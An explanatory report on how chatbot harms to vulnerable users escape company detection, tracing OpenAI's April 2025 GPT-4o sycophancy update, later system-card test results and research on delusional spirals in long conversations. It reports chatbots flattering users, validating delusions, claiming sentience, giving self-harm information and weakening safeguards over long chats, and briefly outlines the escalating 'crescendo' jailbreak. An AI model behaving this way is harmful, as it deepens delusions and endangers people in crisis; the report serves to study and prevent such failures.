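# Why chatbot failures with vulnerable users go unnoticed until outsiders report them

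## The failures, the users and the stages at which a company could notice

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to write plausible replies to what people type. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer them as general assistants. Character.AI and Replika offer companion chatbots, which play a friend or a partner. People turn to both kinds when they are lonely or in crisis. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 16% of US adults said they had used AI for companionship and 24% said they had used chatbots for mental health.

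Since 2025, families, journalists, researchers and courts have revealed cases in which chatbot conversations fed a delusion, gave a suicidal person dangerous help, deepened dependence or turned sexual with a child. Often the company had not measured the problem before outsiders described it, even though companies test their models before release and hold records of what users write. The reasons lie partly in what each detection method can pick up and partly in what a company does with a warning.

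Much of the evidence concerns OpenAI. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI also faces many of the lawsuits and has published detailed accounts of problems it missed. Having less evidence about a competitor does not indicate that its chatbot is safer.

### What goes wrong

Psychiatrists define a delusion as a fixed belief that does not give way to conflicting evidence. A chatbot confirms one when, for example, a user suggests that he has made a historic discovery and the replies agree and elaborate. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, came to believe through such replies that he had found a formula that would break the internet. A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a user and a chatbot build up a false belief by confirming each other. It usually involves sycophancy, a model's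 tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of the truth or the user's interest. Moore and colleagues obtained the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, 391,562 messages in all, and had a language model label them. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages had markers of sycophancy, and in 21.2% the chatbot presented itself as sentient. *DelusionEval* (2026), which replays conversation histories from 18 such users to current chatbots, found that they still show the same behaviours.

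Harmful replies to suicidal users include failing to direct them to help, discouraging them from confiding in family, and giving them information about methods. The best-known case is that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose parents sued OpenAI after his death in April 2025. Companion apps appear to do worse than general assistants. In simulated suicidal crises, *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) counted an average of 15.1 warning signs per trial in the companions' behaviour, compared with 5.0 for general models.

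Dependence is harder to trace to a single reply. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes unhealthy dependence as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real relationships, well-being or obligations. Users recognise it themselves. In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026), Zhu, Coifman and Jin analysed posts from two Reddit forums about AI harm and found that the most common subject was trouble with self-control, including addiction and relapse. One of the forums is for people who feel addicted to chatbots, so the finding can't be used to estimate how common such complaints are among chatbot users.

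Sexual or otherwise unsuitable talk with minors includes romantic role play as well as explicit content. Sometimes the company's own rules allow it. In August 2025 Reuters reported, in a story carried by Global News, that internal Meta guidelines allowed chatbots to engage children in romantic or sensual conversation. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after the reporters asked about them. A test that scored replies against those guidelines would have passed the replies that caused the outcry.

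### Who counts as vulnerable

A vulnerable user is a person whose age, mental state, isolation or crisis makes a given chatbot reply more likely to harm them than most users. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a reply's safety depends on the user. The researchers collected answers from three leading models to ordinary questions about health and money. They had a grading model score each answer's safety from 1 to 7, first without any information about the user and then with a user profile. For highly vulnerable profiles, which combined problems such as low income, isolation and chronic illness, the same answers fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). The researchers did not check the grader against human experts, so the direction of the drop is more reliable than its size. In their next experiment, the gap remained even when the prompts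 included the facts that users said they would disclose.

Chatbots also behave differently with different people. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, had a language model play users with one of five psychological vulnerabilities, then repeated the conversations with a psychologically healthy user who wanted the same things. Replies to the healthy user were significantly less worrying. Among the vulnerable users, the chatbots behaved worst with those who had psychosis or mania and least badly with those who had obsessive-compulsive disorder.

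A company can't use this evidence to draw up a list of people to protect. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, by Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), covers 185 accounts of harm sent to the Human Line Project, a support group. About a third mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, while in 45% the raters suspected a first episode of a new illness. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, found that isolation and troubled relationships were the most common sources of vulnerability, but that sound support networks appeared more often than collapsed ones. A person may become vulnerable partway through a conversation, even if they have friends and family around them.

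### Where a company could notice

A company can first notice a failure in an offline evaluation, a fixed set of test prompts or conversations that staff run on a model before release. People or, more often, another model score the replies. For disallowed content, OpenAI uses the share of replies that a grading model judges not to break the relevant policy. Anthropic reported in late 2025 that its older model Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of single messages with a clear risk of suicide or self-harm. A failed evaluation stops the launch if the company has made it release-blocking; otherwise, the company only tracks the result. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's blocking tests dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, although it also tested answers about suicide and health. OpenAI did not announce until October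 2025 that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models.

In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make the model misbehave. They choose their own line of attack, adapt it during the conversation, and collect transcripts of replies that broke a rule. These transcripts show that a failure is possible, but not how often ordinary users will encounter it. Weilnhammer and colleagues add that red teaming is slow, that testers may fall back on stock tactics, and that both red teamers and designers of fixed tests look mainly for openly harmful replies. Both can miss warm, validating answers that gradually strengthen a false belief.

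Experienced employees then talk to the new model without a script and report how it behaves. OpenAI calls this expert spot check a "vibe check". The employees' opinions can cover matters that nobody has written a test for, but they are hard to weigh against good test scores.

An A/B test gives some users the new version and compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's. OpenAI looks at thumbs up and thumbs down, preferences between two replies, and patterns of use. These measures average how much users like the new version, so a few badly harmed people barely change them, and a person in a delusional spiral may like the new version very much.

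After release, a company can monitor production data, which are users' real conversations with the model. Most monitoring relies on classifiers, programs that label messages or conversations, for example as showing signs of suicidal intent. Companies can use these labels to flag a single conversation or to measure a rate across millions. Anthropic uses a classifier to show a banner with helplines to users who may be at risk, and for a separate study of the guidance people seek, it sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it then had. A flagged conversation does not necessarily reach a person. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI described human review of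 conversations in which users plan to harm others, and said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons.

User complaints arrive as emails, thumbs-down clicks and reports to support staff, and somebody has to read the individual stories and connect them. Complaints also depend on users knowing that something is wrong. In the accounts that Morrin and colleagues studied, relatives and friends mentioned the affected person's loss of insight more often than affected people mentioned their own, by almost 38 percentage points. An early sign at OpenAI came as praise. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes emails that chief executive Sam Altman received in March 2025 from thrilled people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries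 of the universe.

Outside reports are the last stage, when the company or the public learns of a failure from users, families, journalists, researchers, watchdogs or courts. These sources work from whole chat logs, interviews, their own tests and documents released under court order. They describe cases in detail, but usually late and without counting the conversations that went well. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine went to hospital and three died. Companies can prepare for such reports, as Anthropic does with internal procedures for concerns that come from users or third parties rather than its automated detection.

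### Four meanings of "unnoticed"

A family that finds the chat log on their dead son's phone cannot tell what the company knew. "Unnoticed" may mean any of four things.

1. Nobody looked. In early 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and not yet for self-harm or psychological distress.
2. Someone looked and missed it. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that some content had escaped blocking, usually because its classifier rated the content as less severe than it was.
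3. Someone saw it and nobody acted. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the GPT-4o update of April 2025 was slightly off, and the company released it.
4. The company knew and did not say. Meta's safety staff objected in early 2024 to plans for romantic chatbots, and the public could read their messages only in January 2026, through a court filing by New Mexico's attorney general. DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), a Reuters report, also carries Meta's reply that the state had picked documents to paint a false picture.

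If nobody at a company checked for these failures, the remedy is to start checking, which may cost little. Anthropic began testing for sycophancy in 2022, so the idea was available to any competitor.

A company that tested for a failure and missed it needs a different kind of test, because repeating the same one only adds false confidence. The Claude model that did well on single messages responded appropriately in just 56% of Anthropic's multi-turn evaluations on the same subject, which score whole conversations.

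Better measurement does little when a company already has the warning. Fortune (2025) and Tech Policy Press report that Raine's parents allege OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm while the conversations went on. If so, the company lacked a person with the duty to read the flags and the power to step in. Before a launch, it similarly needs a rule that lets testers' doubts stop a release. Getting a company to disclose the failures it knows about takes outside pressure through disclosure laws, independent audits and protection for employees who speak up.

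One company can be in several of these positions at once. In spring 2025 OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but its pre-release checks did not yet include their work.

### How far to trust the evidence

Most inside accounts come from people with an interest in how the story is told. OpenAI published its fullest explanations after public criticism, and it chose what to measure and what to publish. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously because they feared for their jobs. Plaintiffs' lawyers select the worst passages from very long chats, and OpenAI says that initial filings often leave out important circumstances. Tech Justice Law, a legal advocacy group, filed three more complaints against OpenAI in October 2026. Most failures that a company catches before launch do not become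 public, though Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) is an exception.

A link between chatbot use and harm also does not prove that the chatbot caused the harm. People in crisis seek out chatbots, so some would have come to harm anyway. In its answer to the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). It said that the chatbot had directed him to help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it. The accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed are self-selected and unverified, and the researchers say they are not evidence of prevalence or cause. Most of the harm in those accounts began between April and September 2025, soon after OpenAI's most sycophantic update, but chatbot use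 was also growing fast in those months. Tests with simulated users cannot show whether chatbots cause harm either, because they involve no real person who could be harmed.

A company can detect a failure without knowing what the person did afterwards. OpenAI has trained its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions, so a reply that gives them fails the company's own standard.

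## The GPT-4o update of April 2025, stage by stage

In late April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users absurdly. This failure is unusually well documented from inside the company. OpenAI published a post-mortem on 2 May, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries reconstructed the decisions in November from interviews with employees. The two accounts agree on most points but differ on how clear a warning the company had before launch.

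### How the flattery got into the model

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, mostly to change its personality and make it more helpful. For each one, engineers take a model that has already learned from a vast amount of text and train it further on examples of good replies. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, a program rates them, and the training makes highly rated replies more likely. The rating combines several weighted reward signals, which measure whether the reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

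OpenAI meant the April update to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. These clicks are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

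Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. An example with invented numbers shows how changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose the existing signals score a flattering reply one point lower than a frank one, and three separate changes each raise the flattering reply's score by 0.4 points. With only one change in place, flattery still loses by 0.6 points, so training favours frankness and an engineer testing that change would see a model that behaves almost normally. With all three, flattery wins by 0.2 points, and thousands of rounds of training then make the model more flattering.

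OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no measurements for the individual changes. Employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a simpler explanation: the teams that analyzed the update found they had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI's first statement after the withdrawal, also blamed a focus on short-term feedback. User ratings are therefore the best-supported cause, while the role of memory and fresher data remains uncertain.

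### What each check found

Engineers built many candidate versions with slightly different recipes and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Employees called the version eventually chosen HH. OpenAI's offline evaluations covered maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and HH's results generally looked good, including those on behaviour. The company later conceded that these tests were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy. Besides paying compliments, HH validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, according to OpenAI. A test for this behaviour needs prompts in which the user is mistaken, furious or about to do something rash, and a grader that marks down agreement.

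The tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, so they had little to catch. Someone who wants praise for a bad idea isn't attacking the model and may not ask for anything forbidden. HH also passed OpenAI's tests on suicide and health. The company red-teamed only its most advanced models and risky new product features, and it considered this update fairly subtle. Ten days before the rollout was complete, OpenAI had also removed "mass manipulation" from the risks it assesses before deployment, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. A test for that risk probably wouldn't have covered a chatbot that tells individual users they are geniuses.

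None of the tests in OpenAI's release process tracked sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it, staff had discussed it for some time, and Anthropic had been testing for it since 2022. Steven Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) that OpenAI had not run the right tests and so did not know its model was violating the company's goals. He also asked what those tests would have shown. A bad score would have helped only if someone had been willing to delay the launch over it.

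In the A/B test, however, users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries. By then the rate at which people returned had become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. The test was a poor check on this update because OpenAI had trained HH partly on thumbs-up clicks and then used them as one of the measures in the test. A model that had learned to please people at the expense of the truth would probably do well.

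The remaining check was the expert spot check. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, reported that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team opened an internal Slack channel to discuss the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI describes a weaker warning in its post-mortem. It says sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" during hands-on testing, though some testers worried more about tone and style, and some felt that the behaviour was slightly off.

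Both versions could be true, since OpenAI also mentions long-running discussions about sycophancy in GPT-4o, and the Slack channel may have been one of them. The difference matters because a named fault that the company's own rules discourage is much harder to dismiss than vague unease. The employees' account is more persuasive because it is more specific and comes from several people.

OpenAI then had to decide whether its testers' "subjective flags", as it called them, were reason enough to hold back an update that had good test results and that trial users liked. It launched the update, and a week later called this the wrong decision. The software developer and AI blogger Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B results over the spot check. That seems right. Nobody had measured sycophancy because there was no test for it, but the testers had noticed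 the problem anyway, and no rule required OpenAI to delay the launch until their concerns were resolved.

### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Complaints started at once. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days and decided on Sunday 27 April to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

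Once the public had the model, users took a weekend to detect HH's flattery. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and the flattery was easy to catch. It showed up in a single reply, even to people who weren't in distress, and anyone who doubted a screenshot could check it by typing in the same question. It also annoyed people, which gave them a reason to complain.

Some observers saw a more serious danger. Willison told Fortune (2025) that people might make important life decisions based on advice meant only to make them feel good. OpenAI wrote in its post-mortem that behaviour like HH's could raise concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour.

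### The version OpenAI went back to

The restored version, known internally as GG, dated from late March and was sycophantic too. Altman acknowledged on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering and annoying, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because that would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding. So GG again became the default for the hundreds of millions of people who used ChatGPT each day.

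HH was in general use for only about four days, which is too short to explain most of the serious cases. Altman had received the emails from enthralled users in March, and Adam Raine began talking to ChatGPT about suicide the same month. After the rollback, some people kept using the chatbot for many hours a day through spring and summer. It told a mother in Maine that she could talk to spirits, and an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation.

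How much GG itself contributed is hard to establish. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, provides an indirect measure. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common with GPT-5's main chat model than with the latest GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. GPT-4o was therefore still producing them three to four times as often as its successor, more than three months after the rollback. However, the version of GPT-4o tested may have differed from GG.

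An outside test in August also found GPT-4o affirming delusional users. Sam Paech designed the test, Spiral-Bench, to show how strongly models reinforce delusional thinking. GPT-4o's responses included "You're not crazy. You're not paranoid. You're awake," The Decoder reported. GPT-5 scored best, with 87 points. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet scored worse than GPT-4o, so the weakness was not limited to OpenAI's models.

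Researchers can no longer settle the question by testing GG. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) notes that the newest fixed copy of GPT-4o OpenAI offers developers dates from November 2024. Developers could reach later versions only through a label that always pointed to the current one, and OpenAI removed that label in February 2026.

The public therefore found only one of the episode's two faults. People noticed that HH was worse than the ChatGPT they were used to, but they had no such contrast for GG, whose behaviour had become normal by the time HH appeared. OpenAI's own methods had the same weakness. An A/B test compares a new version with the current one, and a rollback relies on the previous version being safe, so neither can reveal a fault that both versions share.

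The harm was also less visible than the flattery. Delusional spirals happen in private and most users never encountered one, so the main source of complaints was gone once HH was. OpenAI had written down the mental health risk by 2 May, but it was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress, and it had no release test for how GG behaved with a delusional user.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, restored it after users objected, and retired it in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice.

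### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In the post-mortem, OpenAI promised to treat personality, deception, reliability and hallucination (a model's tendency to make things up) as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on testers' judgement or imperfect measurements, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give spot checks more weight, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests. The company said it would let volunteers try some models before release and announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

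The best public evidence of what followed is in OpenAI's system cards, which describe a model's safety tests. In spring 2025 OpenAI published them for big launches. It has since published them for updates to ChatGPT's everyday model too, which is visible progress on communication.

OpenAI acted on sycophancy first. While training GPT-5, it scored replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal, which restored some of the check on sycophancy that the April update had weakened. On a fixed set of test messages, where lower is better, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. A model should do well on a measure resembling the one it was trained on, so the drop in sycophancy in real A/B traffic is stronger evidence. However, OpenAI called that result preliminary and did not say how much its method for detecting sycophancy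 in that traffic differed from the one used in training.

GPT-5 flattered users less, but it was still not safe for people in crisis. When it launched, OpenAI was still developing tests for emotional dependency and mental distress, which it found hard to measure partly because such conversations appeared to be rare. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in October, contains the first results from these tests, for the 15 August version of the model and the version that replaced it on 3 October. In conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, the August model followed OpenAI's policy 27.3% of the time and the October model 92.6%. For emotional reliance, the figures were 50.7% and 97.6%.

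OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August scores were bound to be low and do not measure how often the model failed in ordinary use. They do show that, more than three months after the post-mortem, OpenAI released a model with serious weaknesses in these situations and had no standard test to detect them. The October model came five months after the post-mortem.

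In November, with its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), OpenAI made the two tests part of its standard review before deployment. Outsiders cannot easily judge how good the tests are, and Willison complained that OpenAI gave "vanishingly little detail" about them beyond the category names. In March 2026, with its *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), OpenAI also began running long conversations with simulated users, in which a grader checks every chatbot reply, not just the last.

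The promise to block launches is harder to verify, because a model held back over its behaviour may leave no public trace. The cards do show that several launches went ahead after a test result got worse. GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than its predecessor on both mental health and emotional reliance. In the simulated conversations about self-harm, GPT-5.3 Instant's share of replies within policy fell from 92.0% to 91.1%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes the clearest case, the update of August 2026. The table gives the share of replies within policy in the simulated conversations, as OpenAI measured it for that card.

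| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.4% | 98.7% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 99.6% | 96.5% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 98.1% | 98.8% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 99.1% | 98.9% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 98.1% | 96.1% | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 97.7% | 96.5% | 91.1% |

GPT-5.6 Sol broke policy in 9.9% of its test replies about self-harm, compared with 3.3% for the model it replaced. OpenAI acknowledged that the increase was statistically significant but launched the model anyway, explaining that online trials had shown no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. It had given much the same explanation in March, and again in May in its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*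 (2026).

As in April 2025, OpenAI had to weigh an offline warning against reassuring results from real users, but the two cases differ in important ways. OpenAI's online trials now check for harmful replies, whereas the trial of HH measured what people liked. The simulated users are deliberately difficult, and OpenAI runs these tests without ChatGPT's additional safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol also did better on self-harm than every version before June and gave better answers on health. Given all this, a careful company could have decided to launch.

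The online trials still offer little reassurance. OpenAI had explained in November 2025 that undesirable replies in sensitive conversations are so rare, and A/B tests so small, that the results have wide margins of error. Such a trial can easily miss a threefold increase in a rare failure. If a significant decline in performance on self-harm does not stop a launch, it is unclear what result would, and the cards do not give a threshold.

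Outsiders also cannot compare these scores from one card to the next. OpenAI reported a self-harm score for GPT-5.3 Instant of 91.1% in March and 81.6% in August. It warns that its tests, graders and policies change over time and that it may be scoring a later version of the same model. These are good reasons for a score to change, but they leave the public dependent on the comparisons OpenAI chooses to publish.

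After GPT-5, OpenAI largely stopped publishing sycophancy results. The safety tests in its cards for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.5 Instant and the August release of GPT-5.6 include no sycophancy score, though it may still run the test internally. The mental health and emotional reliance tests cover the most dangerous results of sycophancy, but they might miss a model that praises every business plan. Anthropic does publish sycophancy scores. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) cites averages of 1.77 for Claude Opus 5 and 1.60 for Opus 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better.

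By September 2026 OpenAI's attention had moved towards other dangers. The seven main points of its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra mainly cover hacking, resistance to attack and the control of autonomous agents, and none is about sycophancy. The full *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does include harder tests of self-harm conversations in which no single message reveals the danger, and tests of emotional reliance for users under 18. It also describes new evaluations that a model must pass before OpenAI's staff can use it widely as a coding agent.

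OpenAI's internal records would show whether a sycophancy test can now stop a ChatGPT update. A coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed the company's records on the subject in June 2026, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

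## Failures that build up over long conversations

Users noticed the flattery in the April update within a weekend because a single reply could show it. In a delusional spiral, every reply may look fine on its own, because the harm comes from the sequence of replies and from who is reading them. A model can therefore harm a vulnerable user even if it passes every test that scores one reply at a time.

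### The attacker and the sincere user

In much safety testing, the tester poses as a malicious user and asks for something forbidden, such as instructions for making a weapon. The model passes if it refuses. This works without any information about the user, because the instructions are dangerous in anyone's hands.

Someone who is becoming unwell wants company, or an explanation for something that frightens them, rather than forbidden content. The reply that harms them may be the one that sounds kindest. Whether a reply does harm depends on the person's circumstances, which a single test message usually leaves out. Answers that Kempermann and colleagues found somewhat unsafe for highly vulnerable people still scored 5 to 6 out of 7 for people with few vulnerabilities. A grader with no information about the user in effect rates the answer for an average user, for whom it is usually safe.

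Validating and empathetic replies score well because they usually help. A grieving or lonely person benefits from a reply that takes their feelings seriously, and OpenAI trains ChatGPT to use supportive, empathic language when someone mentions self-harm. Such a reply becomes a problem when it validates a false belief along with the feeling. "That sounds frightening" and "you're right to keep an eye on them" have the same warm tone, and a grader looking for cruelty or dangerous instructions will pass both. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that risk was highest when behaviour that is normally supportive reinforced a simulated user's particular vulnerability.

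A chatbot can also reinforce a false belief by being curious about it. OpenAI gave the example of a user who enthusiastically says he can drive around the clock because he has gone two nights without sleep and concluded that he is invincible. In August 2025, the company admitted that ChatGPT might take this for play and strengthen the belief by asking about it.

A model can accept a user's delusions without being especially warm or flattering. In *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same long conversation with a fictional delusional user and rated how each one continued it. The original May 2024 version of GPT-4o was the least warm of the five and flattered the user only mildly, but it readily accepted his delusional premises, averaging 2.13 on a scale from 0 to 3. The safer models often drew on their relationship with the user to persuade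 him to get help. A test that penalises praise or warmth could therefore pass GPT-4o and mark down a safer model.

Attackers and sincere users may exploit the same weakness. In a "crescendo" attack, which security researchers described in 2024, the attacker starts with harmless questions and escalates slowly, using the model's own answers to lead it towards something it would refuse if asked outright. Nicholls and colleagues suggest that a person in a spiral can wear down the safeguards in the same way without trying to. Security researchers knew about this weakness before families reported the mental health problems linked to it.

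### How a belief builds up

A language model writes each reply by processing the conversation so far, including its own earlier messages, and predicting what should come next. Its context window is the amount of text it can process at once. The original ChatGPT's window held about 3,000 words, so the start of a long conversation soon dropped out. Some current models can process hundreds of times as much, so a conversation can continue in the same direction for weeks.

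According to *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), an article on whether AI psychosis should count as a separate disorder, most cases start with innocuous everyday use. Usually the user mentions a coincidence or a half-formed idea, and the chatbot affirms it or treats it as worth exploring. That reply becomes part of the context, so the likeliest continuation is another reply that takes the idea seriously. Meanwhile, the user has had his idea confirmed in fluent, expert-sounding language, and he returns with more conviction and more material.

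An invented example shows how a failure can build up without a single bad reply. Marta asks a chatbot why she keeps seeing the number 47. It explains that people notice what they look for, and suggests that she write down when it happens. Three days later she pastes in 31 sightings. The chatbot praises her thoroughness, puts them in a table and points out that many came shortly before phone calls with her sister. She asks whether the number could be a warning. It says that it can't know, that many cultures have found meaning in numbers, and that she can keep an open mind. The following week she mentions that she sleeps three hours a night, feels clearer than ever and is tired of her husband's doubts. The chatbot sympathises and suggests that she rest when she can. Finally, she asks for a polite message cancelling her sister's visit, and it writes one.

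A grader who reads only the last exchange sees a considerate note about a visit. None of the replies calls the number a warning or tells Marta to avoid her family. But the five exchanges together show that she has almost stopped sleeping and is withdrawing from her sister because of a pattern the chatbot helped her find. Much of the damage came from the table, which made scattered sightings look like evidence and remained in the chatbot's context for every later reply.

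*AI Psychosis* (2026), a study of delusion-related language in conversations with chatbots, found the same build-up from individually benign replies. The build-up was weaker when the chatbot adjusted its replies to the user's current state.

### The chatbot's consistency with itself

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tried to measure who influences whom. They used 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had become delusional while using chatbots, a sample that appears to overlap heavily with the one Moore and colleagues studied. A language model labelled 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion, compared with 15.3% of the users' messages.

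The researchers then built a statistical model with four paths of influence: from the user to the chatbot, from the chatbot to the user, and from each to their own later messages. Each delusional message makes later ones along its paths more likely. This effect fades, but if another delusional message arrives before it has gone, the two effects add up. The effect on the *n*th later message is β × e^(−λ*n*), where β is the strength of the influence and λ is the speed at which it fades. It is measured in log-odds, a scale on which an effect of 0.7 about doubles the odds and an effect of 1.1 about triples them.

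For the user's influence on the chatbot, β is 5.68 and λ is 1.51. This gives a push of about 1.25 on the next reply, which multiplies the odds of a delusional reply by 3.5. The second column of the table shows the results of the same calculation for the study's other estimates. The last column shows the average strength of the accumulated push in the real conversations.

| Path of influence | Odds of a delusion in the next message | Half-life, in turns | Average accumulated push (log-odds) |
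|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | × 3.5 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | × 1.7 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to own later messages | × 2.1 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to own later messages | × 2.6 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The chatbot's own delusional messages sustain a delusion longer than the user's do. A delusional message from the user has the largest immediate effect on the odds that the chatbot's reply is delusional, but by the second reply it multiplies those odds by only 1.3. A delusional message from the chatbot still multiplies them by 1.4 five replies later. After three such messages in a row, the odds that the next reply is delusional are about nine times higher than they would otherwise be. In the real logs, the chatbot's earlier messages raised the odds more than sevenfold for about a quarter of its replies.

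This finding complicates the usual explanation, sycophancy. Training a model to disagree with users more often weakens the user's influence on the chatbot, which had the smallest average effect. The model must also be able to abandon its own earlier positions. Mehta and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after a harmful reply, as well as whether it avoids giving one. The safer models in Nicholls and colleagues' experiment could recover, and they took responsibility for earlier mistakes in the conversation so that the user would not feel betrayed when the model changed course.

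The study does not prove that the chatbots caused anyone's delusions. A version of the statistical model without the path from chatbot to user fitted the data significantly worse, so the chatbot's messages help to predict what the user writes next. But something else could drive both the chatbot's and the user's messages. If a conversation stays on one delusional subject for fifty messages, successive replies will resemble each other whether or not the earlier ones influence the later ones. The 19 people had severe experiences and chose to donate their logs, and human raters judged that about a quarter of the chatbot messages labelled delusional were not delusional. The researchers also did not examine what happens after a chatbot corrects the user, which a company would most want to know.

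### Safeguards that weaken with length

Experiments can test the effect of context more directly because the researcher controls the model's input. Nicholls and colleagues put the same questions to each model with no earlier conversation, with 50 turns of a conversation about living in a simulation, and with all 116 turns. GPT-4o's average risk score, on a scale from 0 to 3, rose from 0.77 to 1.50 to 2.12. It denied having emotions or consciousness when it had no history, but with the full history it described itself as an emergent mind that had come into being through its talks with the user. *DelusionEval*, which used real users' histories, found that the rate of failure to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages.

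On 26 August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards. The company said it had learned this "over time" but did not say when.

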